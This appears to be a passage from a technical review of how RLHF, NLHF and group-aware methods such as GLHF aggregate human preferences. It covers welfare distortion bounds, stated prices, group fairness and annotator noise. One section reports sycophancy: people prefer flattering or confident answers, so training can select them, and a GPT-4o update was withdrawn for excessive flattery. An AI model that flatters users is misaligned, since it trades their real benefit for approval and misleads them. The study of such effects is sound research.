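At β = 100, the choices no longer distinguish a small gap from a large one, but the response times differ by a factor of ten. Response times are therefore most useful where votes carry the least information about intensity. The developer has to keep each time with its vote, because an average over all votes would hide differences like the one in the 60% majority example, where A's supporters would take ten times as long as B's.

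Psychologists built the model for simple choices, and it is less suited to comparisons of two chatbot answers. Much of the recorded time is spent reading, so it depends on the length of the texts and the person's reading speed. Some annotators are also more cautious than others. A developer would probably have to compare each person's times with their usual pace, which again requires linked answers.

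### From a tie button to a price

The most direct remedy is to ask people how much better the winner is. Even letting them mark a tie gives a rough measure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the possibility that some apparent disagreement comes from answers that a forced choice hides. If the 60% majority treated a gap of 0.1 as a tie, only the minority would state a preference, and B would win.

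Developers who already collect ratings of preference strength can use them when fitting the reward model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the HelpSteer2-Preference project studied losses that give stronger preferences more weight and losses that use the stated strength as a margin between the two scores. With accurate strengths and only two responses, weighting always ranks the responses correctly, because the total weight for x minus the total weight for y is proportional to the difference in average utility. In the example, A receives a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B receives 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

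A coarse scale captures part of this benefit. If the interface offers only "slightly better", worth one point, and "much better", worth two, B still wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If only 15% of people preferred B, each of their votes would have to count more than 5.7 times as much as a vote for A for B to win, so A would stay ahead even on a scale from one to four.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use money instead. They ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another and fit the rewards by minimising

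Σ (r(y) − r(x) − w)²

where w is the stated price for moving from x to y. Squared error fits averages, so if stated prices equal utility differences and each response has its own free score, the fitted differences equal the differences in average utility. This holds however often each pair appears in the data, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit depends on μ. In the example, 60% of people state −0.1 for B over A and 40% state 1, which averages to the correct 0.34.

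Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues proved in 2020 that if people also rank all m options, on the order of (log m)² such questions per person are enough to keep the loss below a constant factor. The developer can ask for the value of each person's favourite, then search that person's ranking for the points where values drop below a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of that value, down to 1/(2m). With 1,000 options this takes about 110 questions per person. The developer then knows every value that matters to within a factor of two, and choosing the option with the highest total of the lower estimates loses at most a factor of 4. Annotators normally see only a handful of responses, so asking for every value is simpler.

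### Trade-offs between prompts

Without information about intensity, a developer can be misled even when only one person's preferences matter. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method limited to error-free ordinal comparisons can always select the model that a single developer would prefer. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one. One possible developer cares more about the first prompt, and another cares more about the second. Both rank the responses to each prompt the same way, so they produce identical data. Any method must therefore select the same model for both developers, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

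In the paper's illustration, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, while the other improves two less important answers. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. The same problem arises when a majority of people with little at stake outvotes a minority with much at stake, and it also affects leaderboards.

Noise in annotators' choices could in principle reveal which prompt matters more, as it does for people. Whitfill and Slocum object that annotators would almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two corrections as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so there is no choice frequency to learn from.

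The prices came from five annotators, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating a price made each judgment take about 6–10% longer. The prices were hypothetical.

In one experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts and also said which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on prices gave more weight to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version trained on prices was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO was right 33% of the time. This is good evidence that stated prices help predict how the same person weighs different prompts.

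The gains in full training were smaller. After training on the collected data, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured the annotators' preferred response 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% with ordinary DPO, which doesn't use them. Weighted by price, the rates were 56.7% and 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, ordinary DPO did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, which measures win rates against GPT-4, the version with prices won 5.9% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 3.8%. The results fit the claim that prices direct training towards important prompts, but both models were weak, and none of these tests measures average utility across a population.

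### Are ratings too noisy to use?

Alignment researchers have generally avoided ratings because they expected them to be noisy, poorly calibrated and tiring to give. Random noise is the lesser problem, since it averages out. If each stated difference between A and B contained an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole utility scale, about 45 ratings would still put the average of 0.34 two standard errors above zero. Votes would favour A no matter how many the developer collected, even if they contained no errors.

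Whitfill and Slocum also compared how well models from the two kinds of training predicted prices in held-out data. The model trained on prices had 56% lower squared error. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only this model had learned to predict prices, but it would not have appeared if the ratings had been pure noise.

More data does not help when people use the scale differently. People who habitually give extreme ratings or deliberately exaggerate have more influence, and wealthier people may state higher prices for the same benefit. Small differences of this kind do little harm in the example, because A would overtake B only if the majority's numbers were inflated more than 6.7-fold relative to the minority's. The margin is much narrower for responses with similar average utilities.

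Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. This preserves how a person weighs one prompt against another, but it removes differences between people in how much they care overall. If the majority's stakes are about 0.1 on every prompt and the minority's are about 1, dividing turns both into 1, and A wins 60 to 40 again. If the developer doesn't divide, they have to assume that equal prices mean equal benefits to different people. The experiments had only five annotators, so they could not show whether dividing serves a large population better.

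## Who bears the loss when the average looks good?

Suppose two equally large groups use a model, and a prompt has two candidate responses, A and B. The first group has a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second group has the opposite utilities. A lottery that gives A with probability p has an expected utility of p for the first group and 1 − p for the second, so the average is one half for any p. Every lottery therefore has a distortion of 1, the best possible score on the usual measure, including the lottery that always gives A and gives the second group a utility of 0.

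A model with access to each user's group can give A to the first group and B to the second. Average utility then rises to 1, and distortion falls to 0.5. Distortion can fall below 1 because the benchmark is still limited to one lottery for everyone.

Knowing the groups also helps in the earlier example of a majority with little at stake.

| What the model does | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
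|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Each group's favourite | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

No single lottery has a higher average than B. Under B, each member of the majority loses 0.1, whereas under A, each member of the minority loses everything.

Brodkey and colleagues therefore calculate a separate distortion for each group k:

dist_k(π) = (average utility of group k under its own best lottery) / (average utility of group k under π)

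Both must respect the same KL limit. Here π can assign different lotteries to different users. In the first example, always giving A has a distortion of 1 for the first group and infinity for the second. For both groups, a coin toss has a distortion of 2, and giving each group its favourite has a distortion of 1.

### One policy for overlapping groups

Chat services often have information about a user from custom instructions, settings or stored memories. A developer could use it to sort users into groups and run NLHF on each group if the groups didn't overlap, but real groups do. A 50-year-old who works from home belongs to two groups, so separate training would produce two lotteries for someone who can receive only one. Training a lottery for every combination of groups would avoid this conflict, but ten groups can form about 1,000 combinations, most of them with very little data.

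Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, GLHF mixes the lotteries of all the groups the user belongs to, giving groups with larger weights larger shares. It draws one response from the mixture and another uniformly from the remaining responses, and asks the user which is better.

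The answer determines each response's score. If the mixture gives the winner probability w and the loser probability v, the winner scores v/(w + v), the loser scores −w/(w + v), and all other responses score zero. An unexpected win therefore scores higher than an expected one. Suppose a user belongs to two groups with equal weights and step sizes, and b beats a.

| | a | b | c | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
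| First group's lottery | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.125 |
| Second group's lottery | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.125 |
| Mixture | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Score | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 | |

GLHF then shifts weight from the first group to the second, whose lottery did better on this comparison. It also raises the probability of b and lowers that of a in both groups' lotteries, and pulls any lottery that exceeds the KL limit back inside it. Groups that do not include the user stay the same, and each group's steps become smaller as its scores accumulate. After training, the model serves the average of the mixtures from all rounds.

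The mixture's own score is always zero, so a comparison moves weight between groups without changing the total. If one group's lottery kept outscoring the mixture among that group's members, that group's weight would grow without limit, which is impossible because the total is nearly fixed. The changes to each lottery also prevent any other permitted lottery from outscoring it by much. Therefore, no permitted lottery can beat the finished policy by a large margin in any group.

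### How much data each group needs

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average margin of any permitted lottery over the GLHF policy is at most

ε_k = 8 · √(R · H / (T · p_k)) + 8 · R · H / (T · p_k)

in every group k at once. T is the number of users, each of whom makes one comparison, and p_k is the group's share of the population. R is m − 1 for m responses, or m(m − 1)/2 if the developer draws all pairs with equal probability instead. H is the KL limit τ plus terms that grow with the logarithms of the number of groups and of 1/δ, and extremely slowly with T.

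Applying the linearisation lemma within each group turns this into a guarantee about welfare. As ε_k shrinks, the bound on the group's distortion approaches L/ℓ, which is 2.35 at β = 4.6. NLHF guarantees this factor only for the population as a whole.

The number of comparisons needed depends much more on group size than on the number of groups. Achieving the same ε for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many total comparisons as achieving it for the whole population. Going from six groups to 600 only about doubles the total, provided the smallest group stays the same size.

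The constants are large, however. With four responses, six groups, τ = 0.5 and 3,000 comparisons, ε is about 2.5 at 95% confidence for a group that makes up 14% of users. No margin can exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take about 1.4 million comparisons. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the required number of comparisons grows than for estimating how many users a developer must ask.

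A distortion guarantee that holds for every group may not hold for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, all of whom value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second types, and the other contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second type serves half of each group well, so each group's distortion is 2. But it serves only a third of the population well, so the population's distortion is 3. A developer can prevent this by including the whole population as another group.

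### When members share a favourite

A factor of 2.35 allows for any amount of disagreement within a group. If a group's members mostly want the same thing, the guarantee is much better. Let W_k be the group's average utility under its best permitted lottery, and let Res_k be how much more its members would get on average if each received their own favourite response. Then

AvgUtil_k(π) ≥ W_k − (L/ℓ − 1) · Res_k − ε_k / (2βℓ)

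Suppose W_k is 0.78 and members would average 0.80 if each got their own favourite, so Res_k is 0.02. With unlimited data at β = 4.6, the group loses at most 1.35 × 0.02 = 0.027, and its distortion is at most 1.04. The general bound guarantees an average utility of only 0.33. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the model to always produce it, Res_k is zero and distortion approaches 1.

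Choosing groups well can recover more welfare than any improvement in the method for a single lottery. But a tight KL limit also increases Res_k, because it can prevent even a unanimous group from getting its favourite.

### Coffee and the colour of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated all four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose groups, then evaluated six groups among the remaining 3,369: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with low to moderate coffee expertise, people with children, and people who work from home.

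Each respondent in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the higher-rated coffee won and a coin toss settled ties. The learner received the result and the respondent's groups, but not the ratings. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the respondents and used the ratings of the rest to measure welfare, repeating this over 100 splits. KL divergence from a uniform lottery was limited to 0.5.

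A second experiment used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Four were correct but differed in style and technical detail, and two were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer 104 times under each of 16 persona descriptions, and the researchers combined these ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents. They set aside 167 respondents to choose the groups.

The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, which the researchers identified in each run before averaging.

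| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, NLHF's distortion for the whole population was 1.005, so its average welfare was close to the highest any single lottery could give. Yet its worst-served group did worse than it would have with no training. Loosening the KL limit improved NLHF's result for the population but made it worse for women, people over 45 and people with less expertise, whose tastes tended to conflict with the majority's. Under GLHF, the worst-served group did better as the limit loosened. GLHF also kept the average high, with a distortion of 0.992 for the whole population.

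In the sky experiment, the uniform lottery did badly because it gave a third of its probability to the two wrong answers. GLHF also kept its advantage over NLHF when choices were noisy. At β = 4, the worst-served group's distortion for coffee was 1.09 under GLHF and 1.27 under NLHF. For the sky answers, it was 1.06 under GLHF and 1.32 under NLHF.

The votes and the utilities came from the same ratings, so the results cannot show whether real choices follow utility in this way. The experiments also assume that a step on the rating scale is worth the same to everyone and that the lowest rating means zero utility. The researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, which makes a large gain more likely. They compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups, so another method that uses group membership might do as well. Still, the results show how a single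 lottery can serve a population well and some of its groups badly, even with ordinary ratings rather than an example built to be the worst case.

### When everyone has to share one lottery

Group membership does not help when the developer doesn't know it, doesn't want to use it, or is training a system whose decisions affect many people at once. Someone then has to decide how to divide the loss. The next table applies several aims to the example with the 60% majority, using the true utilities and no KL limit.

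| Aim | Probability of A | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin toss | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Representation in proportion to size | 60% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The majority is the worst-off group under B. Its members get 0.4, although this is only slightly less than they would get from their favourite. Aiming to raise the worst-off group's utility gives each of them about 0.05 more and takes about 0.55 from each member of the minority. The loss in average utility can be much larger. If 1% of people value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at 1, this aim reduces average utility from 0.99 to 0.09.

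In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this aim to language models. They learn several reward models rather than one for everyone, using an expectation-maximisation algorithm that alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each annotator's choices and refitting the models to match. They then train a policy to maximise its lowest expected reward across the models. They report that this worked with GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B when preferences were diverse.

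Good predictions of people's choices aren't enough to identify the worst-off group. A fitted reward shows only differences between responses, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same but can change which group counts as worst off. The developer has to decide what a reward of zero means for each group.

Later work changed both the procedure and the aim. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation, so it offers a post-processing method instead. Brodkey and colleagues describe three other developments. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues gave the model a group label and minimised the largest training loss of any group, without separate reward models. This protects the group with the largest loss, but another group can remain far from its own best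 result. In 2026, Latham and Moharrami maximised welfare subject to minimum levels for protected groups. That same year, Kim and colleagues looked for a shared lottery that represents groups in proportion to their size while limiting what anyone can gain by misreporting preferences.

### Reproducing the split of opinion

A developer can also keep the disagreement in the reward model instead of resolving it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) learns a collection of reward functions. Brodkey and colleagues explain that, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. The method needs neither annotator identifiers nor predefined groups.

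In the example, 60% of the functions would rank A above B and 40% would rank B above A. The collection therefore includes both rankings, whereas a standard reward model has only one.

However, populations divided in different ways can produce the same win rates, so a collection of functions can match every vote without each function representing a real group. The share of functions that favor an answer also doesn't measure how much people care. The effect on welfare depends on how the developer uses the collection. If the developer drew a function at random for each answer, users would get A 60% of the time and an average utility of 0.44, compared with 0.64 if they always got B. Letting users choose the function that suits them could raise the average to 0.70.

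### Welfare within limits on harm

A limit on harm lets a developer pursue a high average while protecting individuals. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the best policy under such limits when utilities are linear in a response's features. It does not restrict utilities to a range from 0 to 1, and it measures each person's welfare as the gain over choosing between two responses by coin toss.

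For each query z, let α_z be the first response's features minus the second's, and let P_z be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact vector is

ψ = average over queries of α_z · (P_z − 1/2)

It shows how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. Person n has a vector of weights θ_n, so the first response is worth θ_n · α_z more to them than the second. Their welfare is the average of (θ_n · α_z) · (P_z − 1/2). Since θ_n is the same for every query, it can move outside the average:

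U_n = θ_n · ψ

Suppose the first response has one more unit of detail in half of all queries and one more unit of warmth in the other half. A model that picks the first response 90% of the time in the detail queries and 30% of the time in the warmth queries has the impact vector (0.2, −0.1). Compared with a coin toss, someone with weights of 0.5 on detail and 0.2 on warmth gains 0.08, while someone with weights of 0.1 and 0.6 loses 0.04.

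Welfare is linear in the impact vector ψ, though not in the model's parameters, which determine P_z through the logistic curve. The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, here a square with each coordinate between −0.25 and 0.25. Requiring person n's welfare to be at least b_n cuts this shape along a straight line, so maximizing average welfare is still a linear program.

A developer could maximise average welfare while requiring that nobody does worse than with a coin toss, or that nobody loses more than a set fraction of what the best model for them would provide. Setting everyone's minimum to the highest welfare that the worst-off person can have achieves the max-min aim. With such minimums, the solution is the same as maximising a weighted average in which people at their minimum receive extra weight. That extra weight measures how much average welfare would fall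 if their minimum were raised slightly.

In the example with the 60% majority, the coin-toss limit is very restrictive because any change from 50% hurts one of the groups. Allowing each person to lose up to 0.02 would reduce A's probability to 30% and raise average utility from 0.47 to 0.54. The limit becomes easier to satisfy when a model answers many prompts. Suppose a second, equally common prompt reverses the stakes, with 1 at stake for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. If the model follows the group with more at stake on each prompt, both groups gain 0.225 on average over a coin toss, so the limit does not reduce average utility.

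### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual preferences to human choices in four areas. In the data on model responses, from 2,387 annotators, the policy with the highest average welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Limits on harm removed these losses, but average welfare fell further as the limits became stricter. A small number of people accounted for most of this drop. Removing one of them from the data would have let the policy move closer to the highest average, which would have benefited everyone else.

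The table shows the portion of the best possible gain over a coin toss that random dictatorship lost in each area. It also shows the average gap between the majority's and the minority's vote shares.

| Decision | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which model response is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Which recipient should get donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
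| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses come from random dictatorship, not from limits on harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship because people gain nothing by misreporting their preferences under it, and because it produced the least variation in welfare between people when choices were nearly error-free. They also prove that RLHF has the same impact as answering each query as a randomly drawn annotator would, if the training queries match those in use and the model answers with the fitted probabilities. If votes are also error-free and each query has the same mix of annotators, this is random dictatorship. RLHF with a weak KL penalty differs because it pushes the probabilities much further towards answers with higher reward.

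In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable gain when a few people care strongly and most care slightly in the other direction. That pattern did not arise in these datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. People disagreed more about direction in the trolley and chatbot data.

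In held-out tests, the linear model fitted to people's preferences predicted 87.8% of individual choices about kidneys and 74.5% of those about model responses, but only 60.1% in a sample of the trolley data. Errors of that size probably make people look more divided than they are. A quadratic model fitted the kidney data better, yet using the linear model's decisions would have reduced welfare by only 1.1% there, and by at most 4.0% in the other areas.

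The method also infers the strength of people's preferences from their choices. Someone who answers consistently gets larger fitted weights, so they count more in the average than someone who wavers, even if both have the same amount at stake.

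## Do the assumptions behind the bounds hold for real people?

The proof that NLHF loses at most a factor of 2.35 in welfare assumes that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that their choices follow a logistic curve with the same β for everyone, and that they prefer what is good for them. Real annotators meet these assumptions only roughly. Some departures barely affect the guarantee, while others remove it.

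### Where zero lies

In the example of a majority with little at stake, A averages 0.30 and B averages 0.64, a ratio of 2.13. Replacing every utility u with (u + 1)/2 changes nobody's ranking, but the averages become 0.65 and 0.82, and the ratio falls to 1.26. If β also doubles, every choice probability stays the same, so nobody could tell from choice data which description is right.

The proofs depend on where zero utility is set, because the linearisation lemma replaces L · u(y) with ℓ · u(y), which is valid only if u(y) is not negative. If zero stands for a response that is no better than silence, some responses have negative utility, since a wrong dose or an invented legal citation can leave the user worse off than no answer would. The ratio of average utilities is not meaningful if the averages can be negative.

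Regret, the difference between the two averages, does not depend on the zero point, and NLHF also guarantees a bound on it. Its policy has an average lead of at least zero over the best permitted policy, averaged over all users and all responses the two policies might draw, so regret is at most the largest average utility gap compatible with a lead of zero. The worst case is the earlier population in which 41% of people value one response at 1 and the rest value every other response at 0.36. The relabelling argument shows that, with many responses, no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller regret.

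| Choice sharpness β | Best possible guarantee as a ratio | Best possible guarantee as regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.47 |

The ratio grows without limit, but regret never reaches 0.5.

Regret is probably the better measure for a developer who cares about total welfare over many prompts because, unlike ratios, regrets can be added across prompts. Suppose a method delivers a utility of 0.001 instead of 0.011 on one prompt and 0.6 instead of 0.9 on another. The ratios are 11 and 1.5, but the second prompt loses 30 times as much utility. Regret still requires a unit of utility that means the same on every prompt and for every person.

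### Comparing one person's utility with another's

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. We can see what each person chooses, but we cannot measure their satisfaction on one scale. Robbins allowed such comparisons as value judgements, but held that economists should not present them as science.

John Harsanyi answered in 1955 by proving that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: every person ranks gambles over outcomes as expected-utility theory requires, society's ranking does the same, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. The theorem is a strong argument for adding utilities, but it does not determine the weights. Harsanyi thought people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's position,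 on the assumption that people with the same biology and history would react alike.

Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 partly settles by convention how much weight each person gets. The range allows for people who are easy to please, but nobody can have more than 1 at stake. A bad answer about a recipe may give one user a dull dinner and another an allergic reaction. If some people's utilities could reach 10 while β stayed at 4.6 per unit, dividing all utilities by 10 would restore the usual range and raise β to 46. The best possible ratio would then be 23 instead of 2.35.

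The Bradley-Terry model also treats two people as having the same amount at stake whenever they choose equally consistently. Francis Edgeworth similarly proposed in 1881 treating the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as equal for everyone.

### When some people are more decisive

Choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap, so if β differs between people, a decisive person looks like someone who cares more. For example, if half the population is decisive and prefers A, and the other half is hesitant and prefers B, the people who prefer A would seem to care more even if both halves cared equally.

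| Group | β | True utility gap | Picks preferred response | Gap inferred if β = 5 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, prefers A | 10 | 0.5 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Hesitant, prefers B | 2 | 1.0 | 88% | 0.4 |

The hesitant group has twice as much at stake, but its choices make it look as if it has less than half as much. A wins 56% of comparisons. If each group values its less preferred response at 0, A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.50, so choosing A because it won the vote loses half of the achievable welfare. Asking everyone the same question many times would measure the percentages in the table more precisely, but it would not separate β from the gap.

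The proof for NLHF can allow for different values of β. It then has to use the steepest tangent and the lowest chord in the population, and the factor becomes

(β_max/4) / (σ(β_min) − 1/2)

The factor is 6.6 if β ranges from 2 to 10, compared with 5.0 if everyone has β = 10. It grows without bound as the lowest β approaches zero, because some people with a lot at stake may then answer almost at random.

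Expertise, attention and fluency in the language of the response could all affect β. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that differences in annotators' consistency affect the results. In experiments on two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The paper describes the inconsistency as biased in a particular direction. Inconsistent annotators may not hold different opinions, however, since purely random ratings would also pull an average towards the middle of the scale. In either case, a developer who filters out inconsistent annotators may change the result as well as reduce the noise.

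A developer could try to correct for β by giving everyone the same test pairs, such as a right and a wrong answer to a factual question, and comparing how often each person errs. This works only if everyone has the same amount at stake on the test pairs, which is again an assumption about comparing people.

### How people actually choose

Gölz and colleagues assume the 1% error rate behind β = 4.6 to put their formula in perspective; they did not estimate it from data. Ordinary agreement rates can't provide an estimate either, because they depend on both β and the gap in utility between responses. OpenAI reported that the people who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they all had the same utilities and every pair of responses had the same gap, each person would have picked the better response about 84% of the time. A gap of 0.36 with β = 4.6 would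 produce that rate, but so would a gap of 0.17 with β = 10. If some of the disagreement came from real differences in utilities, each person was more consistent than 84%, and even more combinations of β and gap fit the data.

The bound also depends on where errors come from. Suppose people sometimes click the wrong button, whatever is at stake. Such slips shrink every lead by the same proportion, so they don't change the factor L/ℓ for a given β. But they raise the β inferred from the 1% error rate. If slips cause half of those errors, β is about 5.3 and the factor is 2.67 instead of 2.34. If they cause nine tenths, β is about 6.9 and the factor is 3.45.

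For a general link function with lead G(t), the tangent and chord argument still works if we replace L/ℓ with the largest value of G(t)/t divided by its smallest value. This ratio becomes infinite if people cannot notice small differences at all. Suppose everyone guesses when the gap is below 0.05, and one of m responses is worth 0.04 to everyone while the others are worth 0. Every vote is tied, so a method can only pick at random, and it loses a factor of m. But its regret is less than 0.04, which is another reason to look at both measures.

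Psychologists have found patterns that no curve of this kind can describe. Ghafouri and colleagues review experiments in which people chose differently depending on whether the same outcome was described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate", and others in which the order of presentation or an irrelevant extra option changed the choice. They accept that a model of random choice can reasonably describe someone who weighs different considerations on different occasions. The model fails when choices vary with the wording or the layout. For instance, if 10% of clicks go to whichever response appears first, a response that always appears first wins 55% of comparisons with an equally good rival. Randomising the order removes this bias, but not the effect of the wording.

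People may also be inconsistent in a systematic way. Someone who reliably prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no utilities for a method to recover. Amos Tversky observed such cycles in a 1969 experiment with gambles, but he had chosen participants who seemed likely to show them, so the experiment does not measure how common these cycles are.

Cycles in a group's votes are less of a problem, since each member can be consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports Liu and colleagues' result that, even with three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues conclude that reward-based alignment is statistically fragile. However, a cycle among poor responses does little damage, and NLHF's guarantee allows for cycles among any responses.

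### Many prompts and one network

Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and let the policy take any form, so they do not address how to estimate what people want on one prompt from their choices on similar ones.

Part of the assumption is easy to relax. Developers usually limit the average KL divergence over all prompts, so a model can move far from the reference policy on some prompts if it stays close on others. The proof for NLHF only requires the set of permitted policies to be closed and convex, which it is under an average limit. If we treat each combination of a user and a prompt as a separate voter, the factor L/ℓ applies to average utility over all prompts. This still requires people's errors to reflect how much is at stake on different prompts, which is impossible if people never make errors.

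The set of policies that networks of a fixed size can produce is not convex, because averaging the output probabilities of two such networks usually gives a policy that no single network of that size can produce. A developer could restore convexity by keeping both networks and choosing between them at random for each response. With a single network, the equilibrium that the proof relies on may not exist.

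Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model must also generalise from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. The bounds assume that annotators and users come from the same distribution. In the example where the majority has little at stake, suppose the minority makes up 40% of users but only 15% of annotators. At β = 4.6, A then wins 52% of the annotators' comparisons, although it would lose a vote among the users. A delivers less than half the average utility of B. The theorem does not rule this out because the comparisons come from a group that differs from the users.

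### Preferring a response and benefiting from it

The Bradley-Terry model uses one number to represent both what drives a person's choice and how good the response is for them. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the difference between observed behaviour and underlying preferences the "inversion problem". If what drives people's choices differs from what is good for them, a method can follow their choices perfectly and still serve them badly.

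Suppose an honest response is worth 0.8 to every user and a flattering one 0.4, but annotators judge them as if they were worth 0.6 and 0.9. At β = 4.6, the flattering response wins 80% of comparisons. RLHF, DPO and NLHF without a KL limit would all choose it, reducing welfare by a factor of 2 even though everyone has the same preferences. If the flattering response were worth nothing, the factor would be unbounded. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer the winner would not help if their ratings had the same bias toward flattery.

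There is good evidence that people respond to flattery and confidence. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, and that people sometimes chose a persuasive answer that confirmed a mistaken belief over a correct one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and named a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor.

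People sometimes have no preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who asked the same people the same political questions months apart and found that their answers on several issues correlated only weakly over time. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. An annotator who must pick between two routine greetings may do the same. Other people form a preference on the spot, and their answer depends on what happens to be on their mind.

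Consistent answers can also mislead if annotators interpret the question differently. One may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not detect the problem. The right remedy would be clearer instructions rather than a personalised model, because the annotators may want the same things and be answering different questions.

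Ratings are not necessarily closer to welfare than choices are. Ghafouri and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose option A over option B but rated B higher when they rated the two separately. A developer who collects both kinds of feedback has to decide which to rely on when they conflict.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not conclude that developers should abandon human feedback. They expect preferences to be fairly stable when one response is clearly better, and less stable on contested matters such as political neutrality or emotional support. But those contested prompts are also where people disagree and where the distortion bounds matter most.

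### Random electorates

Even if every assumption holds, a worst-case bound describes a population constructed to make a method fail. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) notes that preferences in applications often have structure that may rule out such populations.

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, study elections in which each person's value for each option is an independent draw from the same distribution F. They define average distortion as

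sup over F of E[highest total value of any option] / E[total value of the winner]

The expectations average over all the random values, so an unlucky election is weighted by its probability. Votes are free of error, as in the classical setting.

Every voting rule's average distortion still grows in proportion to the number of options, m. In the proof, people value almost everything at 0. With 100 options and about 2,800 people, values of 1 are so rare that the whole electorate has only one on average. Some option has a positive total at least 63% of the time, but nearly everyone ranks the options at random, so a voting rule can't pick out the one ranking that reflects a real preference. The winner's expected total is at most 0.04, so the best option is at least 15.8 times as good on average.

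This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the definition averages over elections but still takes the worst distribution F, which makes the high-welfare option impossible to find. If values are instead uniform between 0 and 1, average distortion is at most 2 even for a rule that ignores the votes. With ten options and 1,000 people it is only about 1.03, since every option averages close to 0.5 and a wrong choice loses little welfare. Neither distribution has groups with shared tastes or responses that most people consider poor, so neither is a realistic model of users reading a chatbot's answers.

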